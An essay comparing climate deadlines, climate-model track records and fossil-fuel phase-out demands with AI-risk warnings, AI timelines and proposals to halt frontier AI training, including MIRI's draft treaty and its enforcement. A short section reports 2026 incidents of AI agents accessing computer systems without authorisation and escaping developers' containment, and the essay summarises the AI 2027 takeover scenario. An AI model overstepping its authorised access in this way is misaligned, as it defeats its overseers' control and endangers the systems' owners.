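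People disagree even about which finding the slogan came from. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace it to the temperature finding, which gave a range of 2030 to 2052. That was 12 to 34 years away in 2018, and the slogan kept only the nearest year. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a 2019 article for the New York Times, trace it to the emissions finding. Both findings happen to give twelve years, but the first implies that something terrible happens after twelve years, while the second implies that people have twelve years to act.

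Myles Allen, the Oxford physicist who was a lead author of the IPCC report, thinks both versions of the twelve-year warning mislead. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) calculated from the best estimates that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040. It could get there by 2030 if it already stood at 1.2°C and was rising by 0.25°C per decade, both within the range of uncertainty. But he thought another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike from school, and he wondered what they would think of the warning afterwards. He also denied that anyone had twelve years to act, because emissions had to start falling at once to be halved by 2030.

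Other climate scientists criticised the deadline more bluntly. Kate Marvel of NASA told Axios that climate change is a slope people slide down, not a cliff they fall off. Her colleague Gavin Schmidt said that "all the time-limited frames are bullshit", since nothing special happens when a carbon budget runs out. Ocasio-Cortez's spokesman replied that people could quibble about the wording, but that climate change was already harming lives. He was right about the harm, but it does not justify the date.

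The slogan had some support in the report itself. The foreword to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2022) links a sharp fall in emissions by 2030 to avoiding "crisis after crisis for the most vulnerable people", but it places these crises in the decades after 2030, once warming has passed 1.5°C.

Eight years later, the temperature finding looks accurate. At its present rate, human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030, at the start of the IPCC's range. The emissions target looks unreachable, since people emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when the IPCC wrote its report and are projected to emit about 43 billion in 2026. In 2030 the world will probably be about as warm as the IPCC said it might be, but anyone who took the slogan literally will conclude that the scientists were wrong.

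### Deadlines that have already passed

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris negotiations for the United Nations, and six other prominent climate figures published an essay in *Nature*. They warned that if emissions did not begin to fall by 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable", and they listed what the world had to achieve by then. In 2020 the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds checked the list in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, published on Legal Planet.

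| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric cars make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Less than 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| Investors and governments put $1 trillion a year into climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
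| The green bond market exceeds $810 billion a year | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

The world was not on track to meet any of the specific targets. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because the coronavirus had slowed the world economy, and Reynolds correctly expected them to rebound.

The essay said what would follow if people failed to act, and they did fail, so missing these targets does not make the warning false. "Almost unattainable" was about right for 1.5°C, since less than four years of emissions now remain in that budget. It was too pessimistic for 2°C, whose budget still allowed about 24 years of emissions at the start of 2026.

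Some older warnings did much worse. Reynolds quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. That prediction had a date and no conditions, and it was wrong. In 2006 Al Gore, the former US vice president, said that the world would reach a point of no return unless it took drastic measures within ten years. His warning is harder to judge. Emissions kept rising, so his condition for disaster was met, but nobody can say what would count as passing the point of no return. Nobody can show such a warning to be wrong, which is a reason to give it less weight.

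### How the climate models did

None of those failures came from a climate model. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. They tracked each projection from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the difference between the two was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

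Ten of the 17 passed this test. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss for two reasons. The physics in the model may be wrong, or the modeller may have guessed wrongly how much people would emit. A climate scientist has no special ability to foresee coal prices or the collapse of the Soviet Union, so Hausfather and colleagues also tested the physics separately. They measured how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat, which physicists call forcing and express in watts per square metre. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts:

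warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model projected 0.5°C of warming from 1 watt of forcing, but the forcing turned out to be only 0.6 watts and the planet warmed by 0.3°C. The projected temperature would be much too high. But the ratio of warming to forcing would be the same in both cases, equivalent to 1.85°C per doubling of CO2, so the model would have been right about how much the planet warms for a given forcing.

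On this corrected test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations. The best-known projection helped by the correction is from the 1988 work of James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose testimony to the US Senate that year made global warming front-page news. The scenario he considered most plausible projected too much warming, mainly because it assumed too much forcing, and it agrees with the observations once the forcing is corrected.

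This result has several limitations. Several of the 17 are different scenarios from the same model, so they are not 17 independent successes. Wide uncertainty also makes this kind of test easier to pass. Some models from the 1970s got the temperature right partly by luck, because they overstated the effect of carbon dioxide and left out the other greenhouse gases. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of the best early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". Climate scientists were also assessing their own field's work, although they published the data and code so that others could check it.

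Even so, the record is good, and it refutes the claim that climate science as a whole has repeatedly raised false alarms. But Hausfather and colleagues checked only predictions of temperature. They did not check predictions of famine, migration or war, which depend on how people respond and are what campaigners usually mean by catastrophe. Schmidt, who bluntly dismissed the twelve-year deadline, was one of the four scientists who carried out the check.

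### The highest-emission scenario

Critics of climate alarm have a better case against how scientists and journalists used the RCP8.5 scenario. It was the highest of the four standard emission scenarios that modellers used in the 2010s, and its name refers to 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing by 2100. To reach that level, people would have to burn far more coal as the century goes on. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as a "high-emissions extreme", included to mark the edge of what was plausible. Yet many papers and news stories called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without new climate policies.

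Critics, including Hausfather, say this label led people to treat a worst case as a forecast. Solar and wind power have become cheap, and the huge expansion of coal now looks very unlikely. Studies that used RCP8.5 to describe an ordinary future therefore exaggerated the damage to expect by 2100.

Defenders of RCP8.5 point out that total emissions since 2005 stayed close to the scenario. This is weak support, because the standard scenarios differ little in their early decades and separate later. Defenders also say that warming could release enough carbon from soils and wetlands to put the atmosphere in the RCP8.5 range even if people emit less. That could happen, but Allen and colleagues put the effect of thawing permafrost and wetlands at up to 100 billion tonnes this century, or about two and a half years of emissions, with more to come later.

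The critics are right about the label, but they have not shown that scientists should stop studying the scenario, since the worst cases matter most for a question like Kemp's about whether warming could bring down civilisation. The mistake was much the same as with the twelve years, in that scientists made a conditional statement and it reached the public without the condition.

### The argument over deadlines

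Asayama and colleagues think that campaigners should give up climate deadlines altogether. They describe how the deadline developed in steps. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and later expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Scientists converted that limit into a carbon budget and divided the budget by current annual emissions to get the number of years left. Each step made the problem easier to grasp, and universities eventually put countdown clocks on their websites.

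Their most original objection is that a politician who faces a deadline may try to move it instead of solving the problem. One way is to let the temperature pass 1.5°C for a while and promise to bring it down later. Another is to hold it down by spraying reflective particles while emissions continue. The deadline would appear to have been met, but people would later have to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air or keep spraying indefinitely.

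Asayama and colleagues also fear that governments will use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures, that a countdown will distract from questions of justice, and that alarm will reach only people who are already worried. They worry too that people may stop believing climate scientists if the deadline passes without a visible disaster. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) reports the same worry about sceptics, who could use an uneventful 2030 against the science. Asayama and colleagues offer no measurements to support these predictions about how audiences behave, though experiments have since tested some effects of alarming messages.

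Campaigners have made matters worse by shortening the deadline. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) cites a headline that cut the twelve years to 18 months, and a clock that counted down the seconds to Armageddon, which it put less than seven years away.

Wagner and Samaras accept that the twelve-year deadline is scientifically wrong but still think it is useful. The average car on American roads is about 12 years old, and some American coal plants from the 1950s still run, so anyone who wants much lower emissions in the 2030s has to change what people buy and build now. A decade is close enough to focus attention and long enough to replace a good part of the equipment. HotWhopper (2019), a climate blog, argues that a deadline is just a target with a date, and that people who will accept more warming can choose a later date and pay more for the damage.

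Jerry DeMarco, Canada's environment commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that deadlines drive action and that Canada needs interim steps, such as a goal for 2026 or a carbon budget for each year (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said thirty years of experience showed that hoping to reach a distant target does not work. His proposal also avoids much of the credibility problem with dated warnings, because a government can be marked down for missing a yearly budget without anyone claiming that the world has ended.

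The two sides are mostly arguing about different kinds of date. A deadline for cutting emissions is useful as long as it is stated with the target it is meant to meet, but climate change has no set date on which disaster strikes. Allen instead estimates the cost of each year of delay. He multiplies emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year by £200, which is within his range for the cost of removing a tonne from the air, and gets a clean-up bill of £8 trillion a year.

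People who warn about AI cannot easily set deadlines the way climate scientists do, because they have no equivalent of a carbon budget and no estimate, acceptable to both sides, of what a year's delay would do. Their dates are AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. These indicate when the danger might begin, but not how large it is.

### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

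Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended. This criticism holds only if someone predicted that a particular system would cause a catastrophe, or that one would happen in a particular year.

The best-known warnings do not predict a catastrophe by a particular date. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calls extinction a risk and gives no date. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but did not predict that such systems would be catastrophic. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

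The critics still have a point about the letter. Its signatories thought that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were risky enough to justify stopping, and companies have since released many such systems without a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the request was foolish, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm doesn't occur. But anyone who thought the next generation of models had a large chance of causing disaster should now lower that estimate.

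Some proposals to regulate AI have set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict controls for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, on the grounds that such models might pose an existential risk. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. Although a proposed rule is not a prediction, people who hear that existing models may be existentially dangerous, and then use them for everyday tasks, will reasonably trust the next threshold less.

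OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Press coverage emphasised the idea of a model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics often cite GPT-2 as the first false alarm. It is a fair example of a company overestimating how soon a model would do harm, though the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months. OpenAI's stated fear was large-scale deception, so GPT-2 is a poor example of a failed extinction warning.

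Hinton made a clearer mistake about radiology. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. The forecast was about jobs, not danger, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on his authority for a date.

### How recent AI timelines have fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the most detailed dated forecast of recent years. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then far surpass people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everyone. The group wrote the story as one plausible path, but included enough numbers for readers to check it.

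The AI Futures Project later graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which it then revised to "more like 75%". At 65%, an event that the story places two years after publication would happen after about three years (2 ÷ 0.65 = 3.1), and at 75% it would happen after two years and eight months. If the pace held steady, the events of 2027 would therefore slip to 2028 or 2029.

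That is a respectable result for a forecast that many people thought absurd, but the group graded its own predictions. The ones for 2025 were also the easy part, since they mostly extended existing trends in what AI systems can do. The later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development and then turning against people, and accuracy about 2025 is little evidence that either will happen.

The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts of when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour interrogation by an expert judge and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. At one point the median forecast was 2033, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2045. By late July 2026 the median was October 2032, though some of the site's other medians have moved later.

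Moving a median forecast later does not discredit forecasters who publish their uncertainty and revise it openly. A median that moved a year later every year would be a bad sign, because the predicted event would never get any closer. Forecasts about artificial intelligence have had this problem before, and a slip of a year or two is too small to show whether they have it again.

Hausfather and colleagues corrected the climate projections for wrong inputs, but nobody can do the same for *AI 2027*. If progress slows, a reader cannot tell whether the forecasters misjudged how much computing power companies would buy or how much ability that power would produce. This is a reason to doubt any forecast of a particular year, including a distant one.

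### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, accessed real computer systems without authorisation. People who warn about AI had long said that a capable system, given a goal, might ignore limits its developers took for granted, and they were right about this. The incidents also show that developers can fail to contain their own systems, which sceptics could previously dismiss as hypothetical.

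They don't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own, or that people could not have shut them down. An agent that breaks into a computer because doing so helps with its task is dangerous in the way a reckless contractor is. To cause extinction, the agents would need to be far more capable, keep working against people across many situations, and defeat a determined effort to stop them.

How far the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would have been if the larger warning were false. To use invented numbers, a reader might give the larger warning a 10% chance of being right. She might think such incidents would be 90% likely by now if it is right and 45% likely if it is wrong, since badly supervised software often accesses things it should not. She should then raise her 10% to about 18%, which is a real change. The change would be larger for someone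 who had been confident that such things could not happen.

### What would count against the people who warn

Most of the serious warnings about AI give a probability of catastrophe, and survival cannot refute a low probability. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe in the next decade thinks a safe decade is 95% likely, and someone who sees a 0.1% chance thinks it is 99.9% likely, so a safe decade would be only weak evidence about which of them was right.

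Each safe year is weak evidence against a high estimate of the danger, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% a year, a relaxed one puts it at 0.1%, and a listener initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After one safe year, the listener's confidence in the worried forecaster falls from 50% to just under 49%. After ten safe years it is about 38%, and after fifty it is about 7%. However, only years in which the catastrophe could have happened count. If the warning is about systems far more capable than today's, safe years before anyone builds one are almost no evidence against it.

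A predicted disaster may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the problem had been imaginary. AI researchers can claim similar credit only if they can name the fault they fixed, because otherwise anyone could excuse a false alarm in the same way.

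People who warn about AI can be tested sooner on smaller forecasts. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred independent events, about five should happen. If none do, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 0.6% of the time. The 2022 forecasting tournament included short-range questions that allow this kind of check.

The record would count most against warnings about AI if the feared abilities arrived and the harm did not. AI systems might come to do nearly all the research at AI companies, run for many years with wide access to money and machines, and never seriously work against the people in charge. In that case, those who expected a loss of control at that stage will have been wrong. They could say that the danger starts at a higher level of ability, and once or twice that might be a fair correction. But a forecaster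 who keeps raising the threshold without ever lowering the probability is no longer learning from the evidence.

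## Demands to stop: fossil fuels and advanced AI

Hinton thought it was much easier to say what people should stop doing about climate change than about AI. In his May 2023 interview with Reuters, he said that people should "just stop burning carbon", and that things would then eventually be OK. He could not name an equivalent for AI. *AI is a more urgent risk than climate change* (Das, 2023) reports that he considered a pause in AI research unrealistic and wanted people to put resources into finding ways to reduce the risk.

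Two and a half years later, Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Whether governments could stop superintelligence more easily than the burning of carbon depends on exactly what campaigners are asking for.

### The demands on AI developers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, published the first widely noticed demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while they and outside experts wrote shared safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was an odd length for this task, since nobody knew how to prove that a large AI model was safe to that standard. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a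 Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not call for a stop to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has focused on the risks of superhuman AI for over two decades. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. It took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) asked governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer clusters that perform them, with no exception for armies. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wanted other countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

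Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the demand in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises it as an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable, with a restart only in some distant future. The book's website offers a draft of the law this would require, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot safely test for that, so the draft limits computing power instead. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to report it first. MIRI admits that many of its numbers are guesses.

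*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes in full the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories as politically different as Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex.

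Signatories disagreed about whether the sentence they had signed called for a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the prohibition lasts until two conditions are met, but the sentence does not specify who decides whether they have been. A short text that leaves this open can attract far more signatures than a treaty, but it gives a government very little to carry out.

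### The demands on fossil fuels

The slogan "Keep it in the ground" has no official text. Campaigners adopted it in the 2010s to oppose new coal mines, oil wells and pipelines. They reasoned that companies and states already owned reserves containing far more carbon than people could burn under the Paris Agreement's warming limits, so looking for more made no sense.

Just Stop Oil, a British protest group, began in 2022 by demanding that the government stop licensing new fossil fuel projects in the United Kingdom, which would have let existing oil fields keep operating. In 2024 it expanded its demand to a treaty to end the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030. In March 2025 it announced that it would end its street protests and said it had won its original demand, because a new Labour government had promised not to issue new oil and gas licences.

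Supporters of a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty model it on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They want states to stop expanding production and then phase out existing production, with the richest producers going first and helping poorer countries and workers adapt. By the end of 2025, fewer than twenty governments, most of them small island states, had backed the idea.

Nearly every government has accepted a much weaker text. At the COP28 climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, more than a hundred countries wanted to promise a "phase-out" of fossil fuels, but oil exporters refused. The conference settled on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" to reach net zero by 2050.

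| Demand | What must stop | Who must act | By when | Enforcement | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Immediately | A "public and verifiable" pause, with no method given | Time: at least six months |
| Yudkowsky's TIME article, 2023 | All large training runs and chip clusters | All governments | Immediately | Tracking of AI chips, and airstrikes if necessary | No stated condition |
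| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and research that advances AI | All states | Within 120 days for moving chips to monitored sites | Inspections and sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Nothing automatic: unlimited duration |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | No date | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
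| "Keep it in the ground" | New extraction, in most versions | Governments, companies, investors | Varies | Refusal of permits, withdrawal of investment | Nothing: permanent |
| Just Stop Oil, 2022 | New British fossil fuel projects | British government | Immediately | Ordinary licensing law | No stated condition |
| Proposed fossil fuel treaty | Expansion first, then existing production | All states, richest producers first | Negotiators would decide | Negotiators would decide | Nothing: permanent |
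| COP28 decision, 2023 | No outright stop | All parties to the climate agreements | Faster action this decade, net zero by 2050 | None beyond reporting and review | Does not apply |

The climate demands get weaker as more governments support them, and the same may well happen to the demands on AI. The climate demands also set no conditions for starting again, because nobody expects coal to become harmless. Most AI campaigners want a temporary halt, so they also have to say what would count as safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team, contains the most serious attempt to do so. Its suggested conditions include a research field that has been solving AI control problems for years, agreement that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence, and a development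 project that the whole world can monitor. These conditions are sensible but vague, and a government eager to restart could claim to have met them long before a cautious one would agree.

### Is the climate remedy really clearer?

"Stop training larger models" is as short an instruction as "stop burning carbon", so the better basis for Hinton's contrast is what people know about cutting emissions. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does similar harm, so they know that burning less helps and roughly how much. They also know how far to cut, because warming roughly levels off once emissions reach net zero.

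Nobody knows which training run would produce a dangerous AI system. Halving emissions would slow warming by about half, but halving the number of training runs may achieve nothing if the dangerous one still goes ahead. Campaigners can therefore make the AI remedy clear only by making it very broad. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* states that, because no one knows where the critical thresholds are, prevention "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

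Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as many calculations as their proposed limit allows. People have used R1 for everyday tasks since early 2025 without disaster. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that one set too high could be fatal, and that better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of calculations. They have a point, but a government would still have to forbid companies to build things that the public regards as harmless.

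Hinton was right that the climate remedy is easier to define. It is also much harder to carry out.

### What people would have to give up

Fossil fuels supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy. If everybody stopped burning them tomorrow, hospitals would lose power, lorries would stop delivering food, and farmers would soon run out of fertiliser. Millions of people would die within months. No serious climate plan includes an immediate stop, so people who say "just stop burning carbon" are stating a goal and leaving others to work out how to reach it.

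The best argument that an AI halt would be simpler than replacing an energy system is that people cannot depend on models that don't exist yet. Halting frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, would not shut any hospital. Companies could keep running their existing models, and Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

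The halt would still do harm, though the harm would be harder to see. If better AI would have found a cure for some cancer by 2035, and a halt delays the cure to 2045, the people who die in between lose as much as people who freeze in unheated houses. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs grow as people invest more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and its new shareholders could also lose money in a long halt.

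Substitutes also affect the two cases differently over time. People who want electricity can get it from wind or solar power instead of coal, and giving up coal gets easier as those sources get cheaper. A specialised medical model can replace some of what people hope to get from superintelligence, but it would not satisfy a general who wants an advantage over every rival.

### Who would have to stop, and who could check

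MIRI's case that governments could enforce a halt is mostly about hardware. A few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. MIRI expects that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to copy this supply chain. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so each centre needs as much as a small city. Satellites can find these centres by their heat and power lines.

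A government could try to hide an AI data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators. MIRI calculates that powering 10,000 advanced chips this way would take about one tanker lorry of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take twenty. A spy agency would probably notice that many deliveries.

Emissions come from billions of drivers, farmers and households, but officials count carbon where companies extract, import or sell the fuel, which works fairly well. A tonne of coal also releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide from one year to the next, whereas the danger from a given number of chips keeps growing because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

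Scher and colleagues put the historical rate of improvement at a factor of three a year. MIRI says that training a cutting-edge model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips. If the trend continued for eight years, training an equally capable model over the same number of months would take

100,000 ÷ 3⁸ = 100,000 ÷ 6,561 ≈ 15 chips.

The draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $500,000. After eight years, anyone with that much money could therefore train a model as capable as the best of 2025 without being monitored. Sudden advances could make this possible sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of normal progress.

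MIRI wants to ban research as well as large training runs. Its *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* says that MIRI takes no joy in either the research ban or the limit on chips. The draft treaty would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they compare it with existing controls on nuclear research. But climate policy has never needed anything similar, since a government can close a coal mine without monitoring geologists. Someone who cares about free inquiry has good reason to resist this part of the plan even if they accept the limits on chips.

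Verification is easier at first for AI than for carbon, but for AI it probably gets harder every year. That favours an early agreement, and a halt would need continual revision to remain effective.

### What a country gains by cheating

A country that ignores a climate agreement gets cheap energy, and its rivals suffer a little extra warming. If only half the world cuts its emissions, that still brings much of the benefit of everyone taking part, though some polluting industry will move to the countries that don't.

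If only some countries halt advanced AI, the halt may only change who builds the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. MIRI therefore insists that every country join the halt, while climate policy can start with the countries that are willing to act.

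MIRI argues that leaders wouldn't cheat on an agreement to stop, because none would build superintelligence if he understood that it would kill him and his family. But this argument works only for a leader who is nearly certain of the danger. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues often cite is reason enough for everybody to stop together, but a leader who believes that figure might still cheat because he sees a chance to dominate the world in the other 90%. He might also fear that a rival is making the same calculation.

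The draft treaty would therefore let its members sabotage or bomb facilities that threatened to produce superintelligence, after sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. They could do this even to facilities of countries that never joined. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be targeted afterwards.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using evidence to do good, debated Yudkowsky's version of this. David Mathers objected that attacking countries that had not signed a treaty differs from enforcing it. Others answered that states already treat the spread of nuclear weapons this way, and that Israel's air raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 did not lead to war. Another commenter pointed out that in both cases a nuclear-armed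 state attacked one without nuclear weapons, which would not be true of a strike on a Chinese or American data centre.

Whether the threat looks reasonable depends heavily on the probability of disaster. One commenter said the plan made sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. That judgement seems too strong, since diplomacy would come first and a credible threat might never have to be used. Still, no major climate campaign asks governments to risk nuclear war over a coal plant. Campaigners who say an AI halt is the simpler demand leave out its hardest part, which is accepting that risk.

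### Why climate policy is a phase-out

Governments phase out fossil fuels gradually because people depend on them, substitutes take years to build, and power stations and pipelines last for decades. Poor countries also want time to develop. A country can phase out coal gradually, burning less each year, and still keep within a carbon budget.

These reasons apply poorly to frontier training. Nobody yet depends on the next model, so work on it could stop without a replacement. Data centres are expensive, but their owners could earn money by running existing models. The most capable system that anyone builds probably matters most, and reducing the total amount of training each year would not control that. If governments agreed to lower the permitted size of a training run every year for ten years, the largest and possibly most dangerous runs would be legal at the beginning, when researchers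 knew least about how to control them. Anyone who thinks the danger is near should prefer a cap that applies in full from the start.

A halt to frontier AI training is more like a ban on new oil licences than a phase-out of oil. The ban stops new fields but leaves existing ones running, much as the halt would leave existing models running. Britain adopted the licensing policy without anyone losing heat or light. But the comparison makes an AI halt look a little easier than it is, because a country that refuses a new oil field can still buy oil from abroad, while an AI halt works only if nobody anywhere trains the next models.

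One reason for gradual change does apply to AI. Governments seldom accept a drastic treaty all at once. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist, and they suggest stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building between states and ending with the full agreement. The draft treaty doesn't recommend smaller first steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. But if governments can only be moved slowly, refusing smaller steps may achieve nothing.

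### The ban that worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of the world agreeing to stop making something dangerous. It targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in fridges, spray cans and foam. These gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, production and use of the gases it controls have fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

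Even CFCs were phased out gradually. The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs over roughly a decade. Governments tightened it as substitutes appeared, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Governments exempted some uses that had no good substitute, such as asthma inhalers.

Several things made the agreement unusually easy to reach. Only a few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to profit from selling the replacements. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. A fund paid poorer countries' switching costs. Scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica two years before the agreement, and they could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one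 banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

AI has some of these advantages. The chip supply chain is at least as concentrated as CFC production was, and access to chips would be a strong reason to join a treaty. MIRI's draft uses this incentive by denying AI chips to countries that don't join. A fund could pay for shared use of safe AI.

The conditions missing for AI matter more. AI has no equivalent of the ozone hole to persuade doubtful governments, and a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. States did not look to CFCs for military advantage, as they do to AI. DuPont could sell a substitute refrigerant, but AI companies have no harmless product that would give investors and armies everything they expect from superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can ban a profitable product worldwide when few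 firms make it and a replacement is available, but much weaker evidence that they can ban one that states want in order to gain power over each other.

### The pauses of 2026

Since 2026, people can no longer dismiss a halt to frontier training as something no company would ever do. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published that August, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. By then, "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter that July, was a familiar phrase.

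On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies, including his own, to slow their work, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once and Elon Musk supported the idea, but President Trump has refused to slow AI down.

That same month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day").

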